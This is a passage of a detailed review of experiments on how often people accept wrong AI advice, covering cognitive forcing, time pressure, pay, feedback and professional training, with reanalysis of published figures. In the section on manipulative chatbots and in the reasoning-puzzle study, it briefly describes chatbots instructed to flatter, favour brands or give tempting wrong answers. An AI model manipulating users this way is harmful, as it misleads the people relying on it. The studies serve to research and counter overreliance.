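People using the forcing designs chose the right ingredient on 57% of all questions, and people given advice with explanations did so on 56%. Buçinca and colleagues had predicted that better decisions when the advice was wrong would raise overall accuracy, but their data did not support this.

The calculated rows suggest why. With forcing, people gained 19 points on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong, but seem to have lost about 5 points on the three-quarters where it was right. These changes nearly cancel out:

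*change in accuracy = 25% × 19 − 75% × 5 = +1 point*

The 5-point loss could be due to chance. If it is real, forcing did not simply make people ignore the AI, because they rejected many more of its wrong suggestions and only slightly more of its right ones. But this does not prove that they became better at judging advice, because people who work independently also agree with right advice more often than with wrong advice, as in the face experiment by Pearson and colleagues.

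Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. With a gain of 19 points on wrong advice and a loss of 5 on right advice, forcing breaks even on overall accuracy when the AI is wrong about 21% of the time. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the same effects would lower overall accuracy by almost 4 points. On the two-part answer, where the gain was only 6 points, the AI would have to be wrong about 45% of the time for forcing to break even. These are rough calculations from one experiment, but they show why reducing overreliance is not enough to recommend a design. A loss of accuracy may still be acceptable if missing an AI error does far more harm than rejecting a correct suggestion, as it might in a safety check.

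Buçinca and colleagues propose using cognitive forcing only in the small fraction of cases where it is likely to help, based on how uncertain the AI is and who is using it. This would avoid much of the burden on users, but it depends on the AI being uncertain when it is wrong, because a confident mistake would reach the person without any interruption.

### Lower ratings and lost time

The paper reports that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, but the average ratings provide only limited support for this. On a five-point scale, people rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 compared with 2.64). They also trusted the AI slightly less (3.72 compared with 3.91) and were slightly less keen to use the system often (3.62 compared with 3.78), but neither difference was statistically significant.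 They found the task about equally difficult with forcing (2.84) and without it (2.86).

The stronger evidence for a trade-off is correlational. When the AI was wrong, people who trusted or liked a system more did worse, and people who found the task more difficult did better. But someone who trusts an AI will follow more of its wrong suggestions whatever the design, so these correlations don't show that an effective design has to be unpopular. People also preferred the forcing designs to working with no AI, even though they were most accurate without it on questions where the AI was wrong.

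A 30-second wait on each of 13 questions adds six and a half minutes to a block, in an experiment whose sessions averaged 15 minutes. Someone who checks 200 cases a day would spend 100 minutes waiting. Requiring people to give their own answer first may add much less time, since it hardly slowed the veterinary radiologists.

### Need for Cognition

Buçinca and colleagues suspected that cognitive forcing would mainly help people who enjoy effortful thinking, so they split participants into two groups at the median Need for Cognition score.

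| When the AI was wrong | High group, explained advice | High group, forcing | Low group, explained advice | Low group, forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Agreed with the AI's ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Right ingredient and replacement | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6 or 7% |
| Agreed with the AI's whole answer | 39% | 32% | 22% | 19% |

Cognitive forcing significantly increased correct answers on the ingredient alone, by similar amounts for people who enjoy thinking and people who don't. The improvement on the two-part answer was significant only for people who enjoy thinking. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing may widen the gap between the two groups.

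The evidence that cognitive forcing helped the high group more than the low group is weak. The paper reports a separate test for each group but no test of the difference between them, and an effect can be significant in one group and not in the other even when the two effects are about the same size. On the two-part answer, the gains were about 9 points and 3 or 4 points, but these estimates are uncertain enough that the true gains could be equal. Agreement with the AI's wrong ingredient fell significantly only in the high group, from 77% to 57%. But it also fell in the low group, from 50% to 37%, so each group accepted about a quarter fewer wrong suggestions.

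The high group also started out more overreliant, although its members were better at the task overall. People in the low group agreed with fewer wrong suggestions because they more often picked some other wrong ingredient (38% of the time, compared with 16% in the high group), so their lower overreliance rate does not mean they had better judgement. In a later study by Jones and colleagues, people with high scores were the best at resisting persuasion by chatbots, so the higher overreliance in the meal experiment probably isn't typical of people who like to think.

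Forcing also made the high group trust the AI less and want to use it less, while the low group's ratings hardly changed. The researchers suggest, but did not test, stricter forcing for people who don't enjoy thinking, since they may need it more and seem to mind it less.

### A first answer before a risk prediction

Answering first had a different effect in an experiment on predicting rearrest. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, recruited lay people on Mechanical Turk and showed each one 40 short profiles of offenders sentenced in Pennsylvania. Participants estimated how likely each offender was to be rearrested within three years and gave a yes-or-no prediction. For the first 14 profiles, they then learned the actual outcome. For the other 26, one group saw a statistical tool's risk estimate with the profile, while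 the other had to answer before seeing the estimate and could then revise. Berger and colleagues later used data from 271 participants in the group that answered first.

People who answered before seeing the tool's estimates ended up significantly closer to them than people who saw them immediately. The researchers were looking for anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen, which would have produced the opposite result. The two groups performed almost equally well. In an earlier experiment on the same kind of task, Green and Chen (2019) had found that people made better predictions when they answered first, and Buçinca and colleagues had cited that research as a reason to test the design.

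The result does not give an overreliance rate, because it measures how far people's percentages were from the tool's, regardless of whether the tool was right. Also, people who moved their percentages towards the tool's seldom changed their yes-or-no predictions, perhaps partly because the tool showed only a risk estimate and never an explicit "yes" or "no".

The timing data raise a problem for using dual-process theory to justify this design. Participants spent a median of 10 seconds on each profile. Someone working through 40 profiles at that pace can meet the requirement for a first answer with a quick guess. The 30-second wait doesn't ensure careful thought either, since an online participant can look at something else until the suggestion appears.

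Later research has not settled how answering before seeing the AI's recommendation affects reliance. Answering first made the radiologists in the 2022 study agree with their tool less often, but Guo and colleagues' 2024 reanalysis of the rearrest data found a mixed effect on reliance.

### Three experiments on matching faces

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested delayed advice on a task that border guards and shop assistants do every day. Participants decided whether two photographs of faces showed the same person. The advice came from a real face-recognition model, which was right for 92.5% of the pairs. The researchers recruited non-experts living in Germany through Prolific and paid them about £9 an hour, with a bonus for the best 10%.

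In the first experiment, 80 people judged 160 pairs of faces. The AI's verdict appeared with the faces for half of the pairs. For the other half, people could press a key to see it, which they did only 27% of the time. This makes it more plausible that participants in the meal experiment often didn't press the button.

Overall accuracy was about the same whether the AI's advice appeared automatically or people had to ask for it. Having to ask made people slightly less accurate on pairs that the AI got right and somewhat more accurate on pairs that it got wrong, though the latter difference was not significant. People followed advice more often when they had asked for it, apparently because they asked when they were unsure. A request button therefore protects people from wrong advice only when they feel confident enough not to ask.

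In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's verdict but sometimes had to ask to see a similarity score, given as a percentage. They asked on 12% of pairs when the verdict was right and 20% when it was wrong. People who asked followed the AI less often than people who saw the score automatically, so they probably asked because they already doubted the verdict. Kokje and colleagues conclude that showing scores on request reduced overreliance. But the improvement on wrong verdicts was not significant, and on correct verdicts people who asked for the score did worse.

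The third experiment tested requiring people to answer before they could see the AI's verdict. Each of 86 people judged 40 pairs of faces without AI, 40 with the AI's verdict beside the faces and 40 with a "conditional" design. In the conditional design, they answered alone, saw the AI's verdict only if it differed from their answer, and could then change their answer. Each set of 40 included three pairs that the AI got wrong.

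Kokje and colleagues express the results as shares of all trials. Dividing them by the share of verdicts that were right or wrong gives the following rates:

| | Verdict shown with the faces | First answer, then verdict if different |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer agreed with a wrong verdict | 28% | 38% |
| Final answer rejected a correct verdict | 6% | 4% |
| Overall accuracy | 92.3% | 93.2% |

Overreliance was higher when people answered first. This amounts to about 97 errors compared with 73 on the 258 pairs in each design where the AI's verdict was wrong. Kokje and colleagues also report that, with the conditional design, people were significantly less accurate on these pairs but significantly more accurate on the pairs that the AI got right. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly.

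The paper nevertheless counts the conditional design as reducing overreliance, because it includes only cases in which people saw the wrong verdict and accepted it. In the conditional design, 26% of first answers matched the AI's mistake, so those people never saw the verdict. Another 12% saw it and switched. The paper compares this 12% with the 28% for verdicts shown beside the faces, but only the 28% includes people who would have made the same mistake alone. If overreliance is defined in the usual way, as any final answer that matches the AI's mistake, the rate is 38% for the conditional design and 28% for verdicts shown beside the faces.

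Participants who disagreed with the AI switched to a wrong verdict only 16% of the time and to a correct one 59% of the time, so they were fairly good at telling when to change their minds. They were also more confident when they rejected wrong advice than when they accepted correct advice. The design could not help participants who started with the same wrong answer as the AI. They knew that they would see the AI's verdict only if it differed from theirs, so when none appeared, they could infer that the AI agreed.

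Each person saw only three wrong verdicts in each design, so the size of the increase is uncertain. There was also little overreliance to reduce. When the verdict appeared beside the faces, people agreed with 28% of the wrong ones, barely above the 26% rate of the same mistake in first answers. In the meal experiment, by contrast, wrong advice had made people perform much worse.

### Partial explanations and questions about a plan

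De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) tested another kind of forcing in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, in two experiments with 264 and 210 participants. They showed people only part of the AI's solution, so people had to work out the rest. According to Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, people accepted fewer wrong answers with partial solutions than with no explanation, and fewer still with complete solutions. This supports explanations more than it supports forcing. If people can use the complete solution to check an answer, hiding part of it makes checking harder.

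Forcing may help more when the AI's output is too long to check at a glance. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied AI-assisted writing with a system that presents a plan and then a draft based on it. Their 214 participants reviewed the AI's work on five tasks, including an analysis of product reviews and a summary of a news article. The researchers had planted a mistake in three of the plans: a wrong step in one, a missing necessary step in another and irrelevant steps in the third. Each mistake carried over into the draft.

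Participants rated the readiness of the plan and draft twice, before and after the forcing questions. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. A second group picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both sets of questions, and a control group only clicked a button to continue.

The question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase the mental effort that participants reported. Answering both sets of questions brought no extra benefit and may have been counterproductive. In separate interviews, 12 people compared the designs and generally considered the "what if" question more helpful, although it was less effective at reducing overreliance.

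The forcing in this study is closer to the original medical version than any design in the 2021 meal experiment, because people had to examine the AI's reasoning instead of just waiting or answering first. Ghosh and colleagues say the 2021 experiment required people to consider why a suggestion might be wrong, but none of its three designs did. Their result is therefore better seen as evidence for a new kind of forcing than as a replication. It also cannot be compared directly with the rates in other experiments, because participants judged whether a long document was ready instead of choosing between the AI's answer and their own.

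### Manipulative chatbots and psychiatric emergencies

Asking people to respond in writing doesn't always help. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built a program that monitors conversations with a chatbot and warns people about manipulative replies, such as those that flatter them or favour a brand. In their test, 150 people in the United States planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot instructed to steer them at certain points.

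Without warnings, participants followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations. A simple, well-timed warning reduced this to 53.7%. When participants also had to write a response to the warning, they followed 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either of the other figures. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment can't show that writing a response made the warning less effective, but there was no sign that the extra effort helped. A flattering chatbot may still give reasonable advice, so participants who followed a steered recommendation did not necessarily accept a wrong answer.

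The most direct evidence against cognitive forcing comes from a study of psychiatric emergencies by Vejandla, Ray and colleagues (2026) in *Scientific Reports*. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that 373 participants made decisions about patients' risk of violence with advice from a biased AI, and that three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of the bias, particularly among people with low Need for Cognition. They do not say whether the participants were clinicians or lay people. The failure would matter more for safety-critical work if they were clinicians, but either way it is evidence that forcing does not work in every domain.

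These mixed results may be partly because forcing mainly returns people to their own judgement, which helps only if that judgement is better than the advice. In the meal experiment, people found the right ingredient about half the time without advice but only 8% of the time with explained advice, so forcing had 41 points of excess error to remove. In the face experiment, the excess error was only about 3 points, so even a perfect forcing design could have achieved little. Predicting from a patient's file whether that person will become violent is also harder than seeing whether a meal contains rice. Before adding a delay or requiring a first answer, a designer should therefore measure how well people do without advice on the cases the AI gets wrong. If they do no better than people with advice, making them stop and think is unlikely to help unless it also gives them a new way to check the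 answer.

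## Do pay, time pressure, practice and feedback change the rate?

Paying people for accuracy and showing them their mistakes both seem to make them accept wrong advice less often, but they still accept a lot of it. Time pressure raised the overreliance rate from 41% to 59% in one experiment and made almost no difference in another. The effect of practice is mostly unknown, because the typical experiment ends after about 30 decisions.

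A short online study differs from a job most in pay, time pressure, practice and feedback. Someone who checks an AI's work for a living may lose that job over a mistake, often has to hurry, and sees thousands of cases. They may also learn very late, or never, which of their decisions were wrong.

### Ten cents for a correct answer

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro tested the effect of pay in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, a July 2026 preprint reporting five experiments with 3,132 participants. Everyone answered the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that online text seldom mentions, so that a language model would probably make up an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time.

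Three of the experiments varied pay. Some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer, while the others had no money at stake. In the last experiment (853 people), the advised groups automatically saw the AI's answer beside every question.

| Last experiment | No AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI, no stakes | AI, stakes |
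|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 27.1% | 27.1% | 7.2% | 14.3% |
| Declined to answer | 34.5% | 39.3% | 1.2% | 7.1% |
| Wrong (calculated) | 38.4% | 33.6% | 91.6% | 78.6% |

Across the three experiments, people with no money at stake were right 27.5% of the time without AI and 9.2% with it. Pay raised accuracy with AI to between 14.3% and 17.3%, about 16% on average. In the last experiment, pay therefore recovered about a third of the correct answers lost because of the advice.

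The paper does not report how often a wrong answer matched the AI's, so it gives no overreliance rate. A participant who copied every suggestion would have been right about 6% to 11% of the time, because a few suggestions counted as correct. The answer key accepts "green" for the turtle and "white" for a football kit, and one of the three stored suggestions for the turtle question was green, while one of the three for the kit question was white with blue trim. People with AI and no stakes scored between 7% and 11%, as expected if they copied nearly every suggestion.

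Paid participants asked for advice less often when they had the choice (4.93 times out of six instead of 5.44 in one experiment, and 4.53 instead of 5.27 in another). Asking less often can't fully explain why pay helped, because it also helped in the last experiment, where everyone saw the advice. Some paid participants may have looked up the answers, but Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether they did. If that explains the effect, pay would help only where people can look up the answers.

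Pay had much less effect on excess error. Paid people made fewer mistakes with the AI, but they also made fewer without it, mainly because they declined more often. In the last experiment, excess error fell from 53.2 to 45.0 percentage points with pay, if declining doesn't count as a mistake. Of the other two experiments, it rose from 33.5 to 35.4 points in one and fell from 47.3 to 43.8 in the other.

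Under the payment rule, it makes sense to answer only when more than 50% sure of being right. Participants without AI lost an average of about 4 cents over the six questions, while those with AI lost about 39 cents. The participants with AI may not have realised they were guessing. In the one experiment that measured confidence, access to AI raised it from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale when no money was at stake, and from 38 to 74 when money was at stake.

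Ten cents is a small stake, and larger amounts might have more effect, as a larger bonus did in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues. But those participants could check a suggestion by tracing a path on the screen, while someone who has forgotten a film, or never saw it, has nothing there to check.

In an experiment with financial incentives, Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024, *Trust and reliance on AI*) found that people tended to follow the AI under uncertainty even when its advice contradicted the available information or their own judgement. This often harmed third parties as well as the people deciding. The 2026 film experiments also support the finding that people over-rely on AI even when they have financial incentives. Neither result shows how much concern for others reduces overreliance, which would require comparing the same decisions with and without a third party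 who could be harmed.

### Prescribing medicine to aliens against the clock

If people skip checking an AI's recommendations because it takes effort, a deadline should make them skip it more often. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that tested this by having people on Prolific choose medicines for sick aliens. The screen showed each alien's symptoms and its own set of treatment rules, which together were enough to solve the puzzle. For example, one rule might be that brain fog leads to low blood pressure, and another that low blood pressure with migraine, thirst and bloating should be treated with tranquillisers.

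Two medicines were acceptable for each alien, but one treated more of the symptoms. The simulated AI recommended the better medicine in 60% of cases, the other acceptable one in 20% and a wrong one in 20%. Participants scored 1 point for the better medicine, half a point for the other acceptable one and nothing for a wrong one.

Swaroop and colleagues count agreement with either suboptimal or wrong advice as overreliance, so about half of the recommendations used to calculate their rate would have helped the alien. A rate of 41% could mean that people accepted 41% of both kinds, or that they accepted 60% of the suboptimal recommendations and 22% of the wrong ones. A split like the second is more likely, because participants could check that a suboptimal medicine was acceptable and stop without looking for a better one. These rates are therefore probably higher than the rate for wrong advice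 alone.

In the first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, alternately with and without timers. One timer counted down the shift and the other gave a recommended 60 seconds per alien, with no penalty for taking longer. When the advice appeared with the case, the overreliance rate was 51% without timers and 56% with them, a difference that was not significant. But people who had worked with timers kept working fast in later shifts without them, which made those shifts a poor comparison.

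The second experiment avoided this problem by giving each of 316 people a single 20-minute shift, either with timers or without.

| Advice | Overreliance, no timers | Overreliance, timers | Seconds per case, no timers | Seconds per case, timers | Average score, no timers | Average score, timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 86 | 44 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Shown with the case | 41% | 59% | 76 | 41 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
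| Shown after a first answer | 36% | 44% | 79 | 55 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Random mix of the three | 50% | 44% | 76 | 54 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The timers raised overreliance by 18 points when the advice was shown beside the case. Each advised group had only about 46 people, and the standard errors imply a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 29 points, so it is fairly certain that overreliance increased, but the increase could be much smaller or larger than 18 points.

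Time pressure also made the advice more useful. It lowered scores from 0.66 to 0.51 among people without AI, but by only 0.03 among people who saw the advice with the case. The latter group accepted more bad recommendations when rushed, but still scored far higher than people working alone. An employer who looked only at average scores would see that performance held up well, and could miss that staff were catching fewer of the AI's errors.

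Requiring people to give a first answer seems to help most when they are in a hurry. Under time pressure, it was associated with an overreliance rate of 44% instead of 59%, and with an extra 14 seconds per case. Without timers, the two designs did not differ significantly. This may partly explain the mixed results for cognitive forcing, since most of those experiments had no time limit.

### A second test with reasoning puzzles

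Later evidence on time pressure is less clear. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles designed so that the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. Beside each puzzle was a chatbot based on GPT-4o that people could consult. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short justification.

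In one experiment, 228 of 485 participants had at most 30 seconds per puzzle and the rest had no limit. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 74.6% of the time without a limit and 72.3% with one. The limit did make the puzzles harder. On a puzzle without the chatbot, 46.9% of people were right with unlimited time and 32.6% with 30 seconds.

The two results don't necessarily conflict. Shaw and Nave's figures cover only the puzzles on which people chose to consult the chatbot, about half of them, so they exclude cases where someone was too rushed to open the chat. People under time pressure also followed *correct* advice less often (67.4% compared with 80.3%), perhaps because some ran out of time before entering the answer. If so, the time limit could have hidden an increase in their willingness to accept wrong advice. The rate of following wrong advice was also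 already near 75%, so it had less room to rise than in the alien experiment.

The effect of time pressure may also depend on when it is applied. Swaroop and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Cao and others in which participants answered first and then saw the AI's advice. Having less time to study the case did not consistently increase reliance on the advice, but having less time to reconsider usually reduced it, presumably because changing an answer takes time.

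### People who overrely more than others

Swaroop and colleagues split participants into two equal groups, "overreliers" and "not-overreliers", according to how much suboptimal and wrong advice they accepted. In the second experiment, a person's group in the first ten minutes predicted their group in the last ten. The test statistics suggest that about two-thirds of people stayed in the same group, compared with the half expected by chance. Overreliance is therefore partly a stable habit, at least over a 20-minute session.

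Under time pressure, overreliers using AI did better than people working alone but no better than the AI by itself, while the other participants did better than both. The difference between the groups partly follows from how they were defined, because anyone who rejects bad recommendations is likely to score higher. Swaroop and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison, sorting people by the first half of the session and scoring them on the second, and the pattern mostly held.

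People who overrelied also answered faster, but the strength of the link is unclear. The paper gives correlations of −0.04 and −0.02 with very small *p*-values, which is impossible with about 138 people, so these are probably some other statistic. Personality questionnaires did little to predict who would overrely. Need for Cognition had only a weak, non-significant association with overreliance, another sign that the differences found in the meal experiment may not generalize.

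If a system can identify overreliers from their first few decisions, it could give them a different interface. In an exploratory analysis of hard cases under time pressure, overreliers scored about 55% when the advice came with the case and 70% when they had to answer first. The others did equally well either way but took longer when they had to answer first, so requiring it of everyone would waste the others' time.

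The same researchers pursued this idea in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2025). Their exploratory analysis suggests that people learn different strategies depending on the kinds of assistance they have already seen. When a system switches people to a new interface, they may therefore behave differently from how it predicted, much as the timers in the first alien experiment kept affecting people after the timers were gone.

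Harvard's engineering school, SEAS, describes related work by Buçinca and Gajos in which a program learned by trial and error what kind of assistance to give. In many cases, people who received the assistance it chose did better than either people or the AI alone. Joint performance can also improve because people accept more correct advice, so this result does not necessarily mean they relied less on wrong advice.

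### Finding out which answers were wrong

Shaw and Nave also tested feedback, together with pay, in an experiment with 450 people on Prolific. One group earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right. The other group got neither bonuses nor feedback.

| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
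| Followed the chatbot when it was wrong | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Followed the chatbot when it was right | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Solved a puzzle without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Solved a puzzle when the available chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

The first two rows include only puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot. People followed less of its wrong advice and slightly more of its correct advice, so they had not simply become suspicious of everything it suggested. The results don't show how much of the improvement came from the money and how much from the feedback.

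The last two rows make the result look less impressive. People with bonuses and feedback were also much better at solving the puzzles alone. Having a wrong chatbot available lowered their accuracy by 18.7 points, compared with 11.7 points for the other group. The difference between these drops could easily be chance, but there is no sign that wrong advice did less harm to people with bonuses and feedback. As in the film experiments, a lower rate of accepting bad advice may partly reflect better or more careful answers in general.

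Most experiments give no feedback. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues had pooled, which they count as 74 studies. Only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. Berger and colleagues argue that the disappointing average result for people with AI may be due to experiments that gave people no chance to learn when the AI was reliable.

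To test this, they compared the "synergy" in studies with and without feedback. Synergy is how much better people with AI do than either people or the AI alone, whichever is better, and it is negative if they do worse. The estimates are in standard deviations, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
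| Studies with explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Across all the studies, there was weak evidence that feedback made a difference. The evidence was strong in studies that also gave explanations, with a Bayes factor of 21, meaning the data were about 21 times more likely if feedback made a difference than if it didn't. Studies without explanations showed no evidence of an effect. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only if people can use feedback to learn when the AI is reliable.

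That conclusion is plausible, but the data don't establish it. None of the 74 studies randomly gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. An obvious possibility is the AI's skill relative to people's, since Vaccaro and colleagues had found positive synergy where people were better than the AI. In Bansal and colleagues' beer-review experiment, everyone received feedback, and participants outperformed both the AI and people working alone, but they did equally well with and without explanations. The reanalysis also measured synergy rather than overreliance, so it can't show whether people rejected more wrong advice or accepted more correct advice.

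Feedback could even increase overreliance on a good system. In the chatbot experiments by Jones and colleagues, feedback made people harder to persuade if the chatbot had always been wrong, but easier to persuade if it had always been right. People learned from the feedback how reliable the chatbot had been, which helps them catch the next error only if some earlier answers were wrong.

Researchers make AI errors common in experiments, often 20% to 50% of cases, because they need enough errors to calculate a rate. Suppose instead that an AI is wrong in 1% of cases, independently of one another. A person who checks 30 cases has a 74% chance (0.99 to the power of 30) of seeing no errors. Even with perfect feedback, that person would reasonably learn to accept everything. Feedback made people accept wrong recommendations less often in the laboratory, but it may not do so when the AI is seldom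 wrong.

### Thirty cases in one session

In the 2025 reanalysis by Berger and colleagues, the typical study lasted one session and gave people no practice, and the median number of cases was 30. Someone who checks 200 cases a day would finish 30 in the first hour or two of their first day. Of the 10 studies with feedback, only three examined how people's use of the AI changed from trial to trial, and the rest reported averages for the whole session.

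A short session may give too high a rate, because people haven't yet learned where the AI goes wrong, or too low a rate, because they haven't had time to become complacent. The timing of the errors also matters. Swaroop and colleagues made sure the AI's first two recommendations were always the best ones, because earlier research had found that people distrust an AI that makes mistakes at the start. At work, a person might see hundreds of correct recommendations before the first bad one.

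Over months, people's skills can also change. Shaw and Nave cite research on AI-assisted endoscopy in which doctors who repeatedly deferred to the AI became worse at diagnosis without it. A loss of skill would raise the overreliance rate even if people became no more willing to switch to the AI's answer. Suppose a checker working alone would make 30% of the AI's mistakes, and switches to the AI's answer in 20% of the other cases where it is wrong. The overreliance rate is then 44%. If the checker's skills fade until they would make 40% of those mistakes alone, the rate rises to 52% with the same switch rate.

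## Do trained people accept wrong advice as often as lay participants?

Trained people may accept wrong advice slightly less often than lay people, but the evidence is limited. In a 2025 study, professional tutors agreed with an AI's wrong judgements 66% of the time, compared with 76% for lay people. The tutors also rejected more of the AI's correct judgements and were less accurate overall.

Researchers can isolate the effect of training only by giving trained and lay people the same task and the same advice. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed public data and found that misleading advice made both dermatologists diagnosing skin conditions and non-experts doing an art task less accurate. The sizes of these losses don't show which group resisted better, because the two tasks may differ in difficulty and the two AIs in how plausible their mistakes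 were.

### Tutors and lay people judging praise

The tutoring experiment in *AI Knows Best?* had 47 professionally trained tutors and 48 people from Prolific. They read a tutor's message to a student who had just solved a maths problem and decided whether it was effective praise. Effective praise is specific and credits effort instead of ability, so "good job" doesn't count. Everyone first completed a short training module with guidelines and examples.

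Each participant judged 20 responses in each of five versions of the interface. One version had no AI, one showed the AI's label, and the other three added a written explanation, highlighted words or both. The labels came from GPT-4, and the researchers arranged the responses so that it was wrong on four of the 20. In three of those four, it rejected effective praise. The first five labels were always correct, because the researchers didn't want early mistakes to put people off the AI.

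The study counts any wrong answer to a wrongly labelled item as overreliance. Because the task has only two options, the resulting rate equals the usual overreliance rate.

| Version | Tutors wrong when the AI was wrong | Prolific participants wrong when the AI was wrong | Tutors wrong when the AI was right | Prolific participants wrong when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.6% | 53.6% | 25.1% | 22.3% |
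| Label only | 66.0% | 75.5% | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| Label and written explanation | 75.0% | 79.7% | 15.6% | 11.5% |
| Label and highlights | 65.4% | 79.2% | 20.2% | 9.9% |
| Label and both | 71.8% | 83.9% | 16.0% | 8.3% |

In the row without AI, the columns refer to items on which the AI would have been wrong or right. Tutors and Prolific participants did not differ significantly in that row or in the row with only a written explanation added. In the other three rows, tutors accepted significantly less wrong advice and rejected significantly more correct advice. The paper's overall rates, 66.0% for tutors and 74.4% for Prolific participants, include the version without AI. Averaging only the four versions with AI gives about 70% and 80%.

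Written explanations made both groups accept more of the AI's labels, right or wrong, while highlights had no significant effect. Tutors who saw a written explanation accepted 75.0% of the wrong labels, almost the same share as Prolific participants who saw only the label. People spent six or seven seconds on a response with only a label and 10 to 13 seconds with any explanation, but explanations did not make them significantly more accurate.

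### What a gap of ten points shows about training

With labels alone, the tutors agreed with 66% of the wrong labels and the Prolific participants with 76%. The tutors also agreed with fewer of the correct labels (79% compared with 87%), so their lower acceptance of wrong labels came from agreeing with the AI less often in general. It can't have come from greater skill at judging praise, because without AI the tutors were no better at the task than the Prolific participants (69.6% correct compared with 71.4%).

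Berger and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate discrimination from bias. Applied to these four rates, it gives a discrimination of 0.41 for tutors and 0.42 for Prolific participants. The tutors were more reluctant to follow the AI, but no better at telling when they should. Since the AI was right 80% of the time, their reluctance meant they got fewer answers right overall.

Wrong labels did seem to affect the tutors less than the Prolific participants. With labels alone, excess error was 14.4 percentage points for tutors and 21.9 for Prolific participants. By the formula for inferring a switch rate from a control group, wrong labels led tutors to get wrong about 30% of the answers they would otherwise have got right, compared with 47% for Prolific participants.

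These estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for the 9.5-point gap in acceptance runs from about 1 to 18 points. The interval for the 7.5-point gap in excess error runs from about −5 to 20 points, assuming a person's scores with and without labels are unrelated. The gap was in the same direction in all four versions with AI, which makes it less likely to be due to chance.

Even a precise estimate of the gap would not isolate the effect of prior training, because the groups also differed in age and gender. The tutors were 22 years old on average and 64% were women, while the Prolific participants were 39 on average and 42% were women. Younger people may treat a language model's judgement differently regardless of teaching experience. The training module also prepared everyone in the same way for this particular judgement, which probably narrowed any difference in skill.

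Some of the AI's "mistakes" may also be disputable. Two senior tutors supplied the correct answers, and a learning scientist settled their disagreements. The two tutors' agreement was 0.76 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is good, but it leaves some borderline cases in which a tutor who sided with the AI was not obviously careless.

In this study, a professional background did not protect tutors from wrong AI labels. They were wrong on about half of these items when working alone and on two-thirds when they saw the AI's label.

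### Officers who match faces

Passport offices use software that searches a database for the faces most like an applicant's, and an officer then decides whether any of them is the applicant. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, a 2015 paper, tested officers and students on this task with real passport photographs and the algorithm the officers used every day. Ordinary passport officers did no better than the students. Specialist "facial examiners", who receive more training and spend more of each day comparing faces, did about 20 percentage points better than both groups.

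Other comparisons of officers with lay people, without any software, are just as mixed. Carragher and Hancock (2022) report that in 2014 passport officers matched faces no more accurately on average than untrained people, and individual officers ranged from 57% to 95% correct. *Automated face recognition assists with low prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024) describes a 2017 study in which German passport officers outperformed novices. But officers who had been in the job longer did worse, so initial training may have helped them more than experience.

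These results measure accuracy, not how often officers accept a wrong verdict from an AI, although they do suggest that many officers working unaided would make the AI's mistakes about as often as anyone else. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (2024) is closer to the question because its participants matched faces with help from a simulated recognition system, but they were novices from the general population. The paper recommends testing professionals and suggests that they might trust such a system more, because the novices' trust rose after they used it. Two years later, Kokje and colleagues also recruited non-experts for their three face-matching experiments.

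None of these comparisons included control-room operators, air-traffic controllers or soldiers identifying targets. The older simulator experiments tested pilots and controllers, but compared them with the same kind of professional working without the aid. They therefore show that automation can mislead professionals, but not whether it would have misled lay people more.

### Experts and novices in other jobs

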